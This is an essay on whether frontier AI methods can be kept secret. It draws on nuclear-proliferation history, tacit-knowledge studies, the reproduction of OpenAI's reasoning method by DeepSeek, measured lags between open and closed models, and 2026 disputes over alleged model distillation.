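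*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* distinguishes between a researcher's practised skill and the secrets that person remembers. The board thought that disclosing American theory to a rival might save it a year or so, or perhaps nothing significant, since know-how came only from practice. If the same is true of AI, researchers' skill would be worth more to a rival than any document, and restricting where they work makes more sense.

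It is unclear whether a government could monitor all the relevant people lawfully and at an acceptable cost. The technical staff of the top companies may be few enough to monitor, but former staff, academics and talented students would add many more, and a democracy's courts may not allow some of the methods that would work.

Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Controlling chips would matter more, because automated researchers need chips to run on. It would also be harder, because a regime would have to monitor the many small clusters that can run such a system as well as the few large ones that can train it.

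## Designing a nuclear weapon from open knowledge

The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known test of whether outsiders can work out a secret technology. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and officials worried that an unknown number of others might follow, which they called the Nth country problem.

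### Three physicists and a committee

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes a test of whether a few capable physicists, new to nuclear weapons and limited to unclassified sources, could produce a credible weapon design. The design had to promise a "militarily significant yield", meaning that a few such bombs would noticeably affect a small country's foreign relations. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, coordinated the experiment's technical correspondence.

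David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates and worked on the project half-time. Robert Selden, another new PhD, joined full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had experience with weapons. Dobson had never taken a regular course in nuclear physics, though he remembered an exhibit that modelled a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. When a Livermore scientist interviewed Selden in Washington, Selden tried hard to recall all the nuclear physics he knew, and he found it strange that the interviewer didn't mind how little that was.

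The three could read anything unclassified, including a large literature on physics and engineering published since 1945. They also received Q clearances, which normally give access to nuclear weapons secrets. The experiment was meant to keep such secrets from them, but they needed the clearances because the law treated whatever they worked out as secret. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes how the laboratory put them inside its fence but isolated them from its weapons designers.

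A committee of laboratory staff stood in for the technicians and computing staff that a real country would have. The physicists had to specify each experiment or calculation they wanted. The committee sent back hypothetical experimental results and the results of calculations, but not the computer codes used for the calculations. They communicated only in writing so that nobody could give hints through facial expressions. According to Dobson and colleagues, committee members tried to answer only the question asked, even if the physicists were heading in the wrong direction.

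The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took almost three. By December 1965 the physicists had a complete first design. They kept improving it because they thought they were a month or two from finishing, and later admitted that they would have submitted something simpler if they had known how long the improvements would take. They submitted the final design in December 1966, and the following April the committee tested it on paper and baked a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club".

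The total effort was about three person-years. Dobson and colleagues say that almost half of this went on writing reports, whereas in the 1967 summary the physicists themselves put the final report at only half a person-year. They warned against subtracting all of that time from the total, since writing had helped them understand the problem.

The laboratory called the experiment a success. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials at the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and elsewhere. In January 2025 the National Security Archive (2025), a group that obtains and publishes declassified records, released a heavily censored transcript. It also published an invitation to one briefing, which credits "three young PhD physicists, working part-time" with a workable design. The transcript includes a question about what the two would now tell their spies to steal, but censors removed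 the answer.

### Would the bomb have worked?

Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design with better computer codes than the three young physicists had. Their critique appears in Frank's summary report, with most of the technical content blacked out. They disagreed with two of the design's numbers and thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. They also noted that the young physicists had chosen the harder of two known types of bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem, whereas a government might have wanted quick results. The young physicists said they could have designed the simpler type much sooner, so this criticism makes the task look easier.

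The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the experiment shows what people usually take it to show. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) pointed out that, in the summary report, only the physicists themselves seemed to expect the design to work as planned. Wellerstein guessed that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Decades later, Dobson told a journalist that Frank had told the two physicists their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. This remark was the main evidence for a higher yield, but Wellerstein considered it too vague to mean much.

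The papers released in 2025 only partly answer his objection. They show that Frank told officials with security clearances at the time that the experiment had succeeded. But Frank had helped run it, and readers still can't see the calculations. The physicists probably designed something that would have exploded, but with only a rough idea of how large the explosion would be. A country that wanted a few bombs to frighten its neighbours might settle for that.

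Working inside a weapons laboratory may have helped Dobson and Selden a little. They reported every possible hint they had picked up, including an unprompted remark about thermonuclear weapons from a colleague, whom Dobson cut off before leaving. In Frank's summary report, Dobson explains that such remarks were clues only because the physicists knew the speakers were weapons experts. Former staff of a frontier AI project could give hints in the same way, just by showing interest in one published method but not another.

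The experiment also left out most of what a country would have to do. Under its rules, the physicists were to assume they could have any material in any shape, so they never had to obtain fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), solve engineering problems or manufacture parts. An appendix to the summary report estimated that plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. The design work, at three person-years, was tiny by comparison. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to nuclear proliferation, which is consistent with the argument for controlling AI through chips.

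### Secret from birth

The US government itself had published some of the basic knowledge. In August 1945, days after the atomic bombings of Japan, it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of the bomb project, usually called the Smyth Report. OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information, still lists the report among its sources on the centrifuge method of separating uranium.

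But in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing fissionable materials and control over a new category of information called Restricted Data. The 1954 version of the law defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

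Restricted Data is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Most other government secrets begin when an official decides to classify something. In a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, the government said Congress wanted to prevent anyone from disclosing sensitive information before officials could assess it, and applied the rule even to a private citizen's original work. The Livermore physicists therefore needed clearances to keep their own notebooks.

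If a legislature passed a similar law for AI, a student who thought of a better training method would have to keep it secret even before any official had heard of it. Although the law would be simple to write, people would have trouble obeying it. A physicist usually knows when an idea concerns a bomb, but a method for training frontier models may look much like one for training small, harmless models.

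### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, maintained that the information was already in the public domain. According to the federal judge's ruling in the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), besides collecting the information, Morland needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and had to ask the right questions or guess correctly.

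On 27 February the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer told officials the magazine would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the next day, and Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order blocking publication the day after that. At a hearing on 26 March he offered to appoint a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives to mediate. The two sides did not settle, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the secret parts before a trial.

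The government claimed it could classify information from the public domain if somebody had combined the pieces into something dangerous. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the same facts, and that other countries already had them or could get them. Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public. He doubted that anyone could use it as a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a group of imaginative scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". He noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American one.

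Warren also compared the harm from the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the error later, but wrongly allowing publication could lead to an irreversible nuclear war. Supporters of restrictions on AI research use much the same argument. It justifies a great deal of censorship if a court accepts the government's account of the danger, and Warren admitted that wise and patriotic experts disagreed about that danger.

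In June Warren heard arguments in closed court on the magazine's request to lift the injunction. By September, another newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, had printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out similar ideas about the bomb. The government then dropped its case. The Harvard Crimson editorial *At Last* welcomed the decision and said Morland's article would appear in the magazine's next issue.

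The injunction lasted about six months. It failed because it restrained only the magazine, its staff and Morland, and could not stop a stranger from reaching similar conclusions. A ban on publishing AI methods would have the same weakness, and there are far more people working on AI than there were amateurs interested in hydrogen bombs.

No higher court ruled on the injunction, which leaves open the main legal question of whether the US Constitution allows the government to treat something as secret if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. Warren thought the Atomic Energy Act was the most important difference between this case and that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish. He added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. Other judges may not agree, so a government that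 wanted similar power over AI research would be wise to get a statute first.

### Countries that built their own centrifuges

The Livermore experiment did not cover producing fissile material, which many countries have since learned to do. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine that separates the kind of uranium used in weapons. He studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

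Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 countries out of 20 that built enrichment facilities without outside help.

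American scientists had failed at the same task during the war. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) retells the story from an earlier article by Kemp. The bomb project concentrated its centrifuge research in one laboratory, which never got the machines to run reliably, and the project gave up on them in 1944. In the early 1950s, a team in the Soviet Union that included Gernot Zippe, a captured Austrian physicist, solved the problem by combining engineering ideas that mostly dated from around 1900.

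This history suggests that rediscovery is hard to predict. A well-funded group with everything it needed missed the answer, and a group of prisoners found it. An exclusive AI project could also miss something because all its researchers work under one leadership, and a small team elsewhere might find it. Secrecy did not help the United States much once others had found the answer. In 1960 it tried to classify centrifuge research again, but the main advances had come from abroad. As Wellerstein observes, the rule therefore restricted scientists in the United States while Europeans could carry on more freely.

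Kemp's results don't mean that any country could succeed quickly. Some of the independent programmes were in industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden. An early American estimate, published by the National Security Archive, was that countries with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country. Libya failed, and Kemp blames its political and bureaucratic institutions more than a lack of technology. Some governments preferred to copy. The United States had tried since 1954 to keep centrifuges from other countries (National Security Archive, 2015), but A. Q. Khan still stole designs for Pakistan.

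Kemp would keep some export controls, because they make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges, but he would put more effort into changing governments' motives. Most countries that could enrich uranium have not built weapons, he told MIT News, partly because they value good relations with other countries. Motives are harder to change with frontier AI, because companies also expect large profits from it, and a company that has rediscovered a method will usually want to use it.

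### What rediscovery depends on

Dobson and his colleagues knew that a bomb was possible, an advantage the wartime scientists at Los Alamos lacked. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off" (quoted in Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). After Hiroshima, no government could keep that secret. The public already knows what current AI models can do, so a regime cannot hide that such models are possible. A sanctioned project could hide later advances only if it kept its new models, and any striking results from them, secret.

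Outsiders also need good scientific training, though not in the secret field itself. Frank described the three physicists as typical Livermore recruits, but he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the job. The laboratory was selective, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Even excellent scientists can overlook something simple. Warren cited a French team in the late 1930s that failed to take full account of how neutrons from fission cause further fissions, and no nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year. Dobson and Selden thought finding the right questions was a major part of their problem. Frank believed that stolen blueprints would convey much less than people imagined, an early form of the argument from tacit knowledge.

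The third requirement is a way to test ideas. The Livermore committee gave the physicists test results on request, but a real country would have needed its own means of testing. Without a full explosion, the physicists still couldn't be sure of their design's yield, and they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing. Wellerstein attributes American and Soviet confidence in their weapons to thousands of test explosions. A centrifuge is much easier to test, since engineers can build one, run it and fix what goes wrong. A small centrifuge plant is also hard to detect from a distance.

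AI methods fall somewhere between the two. A team with a few chips can try many ideas in days, but it may not find out whether a method still works in a frontier training run, where problems like DeepSeek's jumps in training error can appear. A regime that controlled large chip clusters would deny outsiders those tests, even if it left them free to read and think about the methods.

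## What written accounts leave out

Dobson and Selden only had to design a bomb on paper. People who try to build something from other people's papers often can't make it work, even when the science is public, because the authors had skills they never wrote down. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi had a political motive, because he opposed state planning of science and thought such knowledge was too personal for any state to possess. A government that wanted to contain it would have to control the people who have it.

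### Seven laboratories and one laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got beyond about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

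Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, with preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved people moving for a long period. Scientists often went home after a single visit, failed and had to ask again. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

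In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the papers left out. A scientist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor raised on a metal frame, close to the electrode.

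Sometimes even the experts did not know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried this found it impossible, and Collins thought it had lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

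The scientists were also competing, so they deliberately withheld some knowledge that they could have written down. Some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained "enough to show that you've done it, but never enough to enable anyone else". The difference between withheld and tacit knowledge matters for containment, because a thief can copy a withheld fact if it is in a file somewhere, but can't copy a skill.

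Collins admitted that a new experimental field suited his argument unusually well. He also mentioned in a footnote that a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, so strong teams already working on the problem might have needed little help. But scientists in Russia measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy, about 20 years before anyone in the West could repeat the result in 1999. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) blamed at least some of that delay on a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

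### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

A skill that exists only in people can disappear if they stop practising it and train no successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. People could still build them again, but even with the old documents they would partly have to reinvent them.

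The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, discussing only unclassified matters. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes designers who relied on computer programs of up to a million lines but did not fully trust them. One interviewee said the programs explained at best 95% of the physics and sometimes only half. A prediction within 25% of the actual explosive yield counted as pretty good. Designers therefore had to judge which parts of a program to believe, and a new designer might take ten years to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

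The wartime project was also much harder than the physics had led people to expect. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. Within a few years the Los Alamos laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of them worked on engineering problems that nobody had expected to be difficult, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

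MacKenzie and Spinardi then compared the later programmes. Every one seems to have taken longer than the first. If a design were enough, later countries should have been faster, because they knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how it worked.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
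| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |

Britain is the most interesting case because it had people as well as information. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their records behind, but some helped write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve or react with. The explosive charges also shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the British team ended up filling the gaps with adhesive tape.

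According to a review by Taber (2013), Collins later argued that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to groups rather than individuals. The British experience fits this reasonably well. Each member of the mission had seen part of the work, and a project that hired two or three of them would have had larger gaps in its knowledge.

### Fogbank and anthrax

The United States has not designed and tested a new nuclear weapon for decades, which offers some evidence of what happens when the work stops. Gusterson (2005) described design teams so unsure of their ageing weapons that even a change of epoxy glue could frighten them. A few years later, the government found that it could no longer make one of the materials used in its weapons.

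Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a submarine missile warhead. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. The government needed more when it began to refurbish the warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The programme lost about a year and tens of millions of dollars.

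According to an account Los Alamos published the same year, the new material had problems even after engineers had reconstructed the old process. They eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that modern cleaning was removing it. The original workers had not known this, so no retired expert could have told the engineers about it. Lost skill, the usual explanation of the Fogbank story, was therefore only part of the problem. The engineers recovered the process anyway, and came to understand it better than the people who had invented it.

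Skill can be hard to transfer even when people within the same programme want to share it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff received documents from the military laboratories that had developed it, but they still needed experienced people from those laboratories and several years of work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difficulty to how the work was organised, including secrecy rules that kept specialists from talking to one another. Dividing a secret AI project into sealed compartments would probably slow it down in the same way.

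### Other reasons a programme may be slow

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves acknowledge that a country in the table of weapons programmes may have taken longer because it was poorer or in less of a hurry. Wartime America had almost unlimited money and believed it was racing Germany. Britain had less to spend on producing plutonium, and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. Nearly every programme also had to make its own uranium or plutonium, so the dates do not show how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie rules out any conclusion of the form "It takes *x* months or years to design a nuclear weapon".

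Other parts of the evidence have similar problems. When Livermore opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests in 1953 failed, one so badly that it left the bomb's tower standing. But Livermore had chosen to try a different material instead of copying a proven design. Many of the designers who stressed their own judgement opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in stressing it. The sociologists answer that the few designers who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement either.

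Hydrogen bombs fit the theory less well. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first thermonuclear test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. Once a country had an experienced weapons laboratory, knowing that the next step was possible seems to have helped it more than lacking the Americans' skills held it back.

Iraq is better evidence that money cannot easily replace skill. Its programme had high priority, plenty of money and foreign equipment, and its scientists had searched the open literature thoroughly. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, after about fifteen years of work, and a lack of skilled people was the programme's main weakness. However, Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route to fissile material.

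Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but probably won't stop it. The evidence supports this. The delay could still help a regime by giving inspectors more time to notice the programme. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction and suggests that, after a long enough break, other countries might detect an attempt to rebuild the bomb before it succeeded.

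### How much of this applies to AI

Training methods are mostly code, which copies exactly. Someone who stole DeepSeek's training software would get every setting in it, including any whose importance the engineers had never noticed. A program has to specify everything the computer should do, whereas a circuit diagram doesn't show where the capacitor goes. If the Fogbank process had been software, a copy would have included the impurity. Small training runs also give quick feedback. A stolen copy of the code should therefore be much more useful than stolen drawings of a bomb.

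Published papers are more like the laser articles. A reader of DeepSeek's two paragraphs on training data cannot tell which details the company kept secret and which its engineers thought too obvious to mention.

Judgement probably matters most when a large run goes wrong. In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the training error shot up, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier saved copy, after deciding which copy was still healthy. They wrote down some of the signs they looked for, so part of this skill is now public. DeepSeek's engineers are still puzzled by their own remedies, much like the laser builder who told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of his device.

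Practitioners also believe that few people have the best judgement about large training runs. David Luan puts the number at fewer than 150, which is similar to the estimate of fifty good weapons designers. Both estimates come from insiders, and people who work in AI benefit when employers think their skill is scarce. The apprenticeship in AI, however, must be much shorter than a weapons designer's ten years, because large language models have not existed that long. Capable people seem to learn the work in a few years if they have enough chips to practise on.

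Tacit skills also tend to get built into ordinary tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Something similar happens in AI when a team releases its training software, as the K2 Team did. Under a halt lasting decades, the remaining skill would fade as its holders retired, but anyone starting again would still have the code. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the tacit part of bomb design might vanish within two generations. The equivalent period for AI is unknown, and recovery would probably be faster than for bombs.

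If the failure of the laser middlemen is any guide, a rival recruiting from a closed project would do best to hire people who had run large training jobs themselves. A government would then have fewer people to worry about than everyone who had worked at an AI company. However, no one appears to have studied AI laboratories as Collins studied laser laboratories, recording who tried to reproduce a method, whom they telephoned or hired, and whether they could have succeeded without that help. Without such a study, it is hard to tell whether a replication was fast because the paper was sufficient or because someone on the team had used the method before.

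## How quickly frontier AI methods have been reproduced

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and kept the training method secret. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, another reasoning model, with a paper explaining how to train one. This is the clearest case so far of outsiders reproducing a frontier AI method that its inventor had kept secret.

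### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its reasoning model o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and beat PhD-level accuracy on a set of science problems. The announcement revealed little about the method except that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, without much data.

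Users couldn't see that chain of thought. The software developer Simon Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers were paying for reasoning tokens they couldn't see. In October, three of the model's developers gave a talk on OpenAI's forum about how reinforcement learning led o1 to break problems into steps and correct its own errors (recorded as OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, 2024).

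Outsiders therefore knew by the autumn that the approach worked and roughly what it was. They did not know whether OpenAI had rewarded correct final answers, good individual steps or something else. They also did not know how much computation the training took, or whether a model first had to study examples of good reasoning.

DeepSeek found that a simple reward was enough. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, describes how the company started from its existing V3 model and trained a trial version called R1-Zero without any human-written reasoning. A program checked whether the answer was correct, for example by running the code, and whether the output had the required format. The learning algorithm, GRPO, takes a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage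 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times, and the two correct answers earn 1 and the others 0. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek had published GRPO in early 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI had used o1.

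R1-Zero could reason, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For the full model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes collecting thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before a round of reinforcement learning. The engineers then combined the model's best answers with other material, about 800,000 samples in all, for ordinary training on examples. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

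DeepSeek most likely rediscovered the core method. It already had the algorithm, and R1-Zero's mixing of languages suggests a model that developed its own way of reasoning rather than one that copied polished text. But the four months between the releases of o1 and R1 may not be how long reproduction took, because DeepSeek may have started before September and OpenAI must have had its method for some time before announcing o1.

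Hints probably helped too. Once OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning on a chain of thought was worth a large budget, other teams could drop less promising ideas, though nobody can say how much time this saved DeepSeek. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a similar advantage.

Distillation is a weaker explanation for the core method, because o1's reasoning was hidden and its answers alone would have taught a student model much less. Copied text could still have entered DeepSeek's training through the examples of readable reasoning or through V3's original training data. DeepSeek has not released either set, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

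By then, OpenAI had already announced its next reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024, according to a table published by Epoch AI. DeepSeek had caught up with the first version of the method, and its paper ended much of the secrecy around that method. Any team with a good base model could now follow the same steps without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

### How far open models trail closed ones

One success says little about the usual delay. Epoch AI estimates that delay by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which run only on computers that their developers control. It gives each model a score on an index that combines many benchmarks. Let $O_t$ be the score of the best open model on day $t$, and $S_s$ the best score that any model had reached by an earlier day $s$. The lag on day $t$ is

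$$g(t) = t - \max\{\, s : \Pr(O_t > S_s) \ge 0.05 \,\}$$

The probability comes from recalculating the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model therefore counts as caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025.

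That test is lenient. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has a central estimate of 151.6. That is below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but K2.6's uncertainty range of 148 to 159 includes Gemini's score.

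The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which might take an expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse in the simulated attack.

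Other estimates fall in a similar range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general lag based on outside data, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index of general capability. The Decoder reported on a Lyptus Research study of offensive hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a figure for cyber capabilities from October 2026.

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
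|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb | General capability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 |
| AISI | General capability, outside data | 4 to 8 |
| AISI | Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Hacking, recent open models, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Offensive hacking, 2026 | 5.7 |
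| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### Results are not the same as know-how

These figures compare finished models, which depend on chips as well as know-how. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, about a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. A company with a tenth of the leader's computation may know nearly as much and still release a weaker model, and release it later, so the lag can overstate the difference in know-how.

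The lag can also understate how far other developers are behind the leading companies. A company that distils a rival's model gets some of the results without learning how the rival produced them. Epoch AI warns that developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, since these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The leading closed companies also don't always release their best models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, adds that comparisons of open and closed models use simple test setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to work with.

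An open model can also match a closed model released only a few months earlier and still score well below the best closed model. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index, the same as a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time already scored 60. AISI likewise says its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

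### What the distillation disputes establish

In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying some of the abilities of its Claude models. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepted that distillation is a common and legitimate way for companies to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected that these three had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) described this as a new turn in a long debate over how to distinguish fraud from normal industry practice.

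Anthropic repeated the charge on a larger scale that September in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It now named seven Chinese laboratories, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the number of exchanges it attributed to each of the main ones:

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
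| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

If the count for Alibaba is right, the company averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a laboratory could match the size of R1's 800,000-sample stage in half a day, although many of the exchanges would be useless for training. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used Claude to help build training infrastructure and study model designs. That would have given Alibaba's engineers some know-how as well as training data.

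The accused and their government deny wrongdoing. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the American claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. US officials made similar claims about its Kimi K3 model in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers found the evidence lacking and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

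OpenAI joined the accusers on 30 September, according to Ruberry's (2026) *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI linked a distillation campaign to more than 15,000 users and said people connected with Moonshot were behind a core group of them. But according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, nobody has independently published the server logs, account records or training data that would settle the matter.

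Both sides have commercial reasons for their claims. Two American companies have separately described large campaigns in some detail, so heavy querying probably took place. It is much less clear how good the Chinese models would have been without it. Kimi K3 could both contain real inventions and have been trained on Claude's answers.

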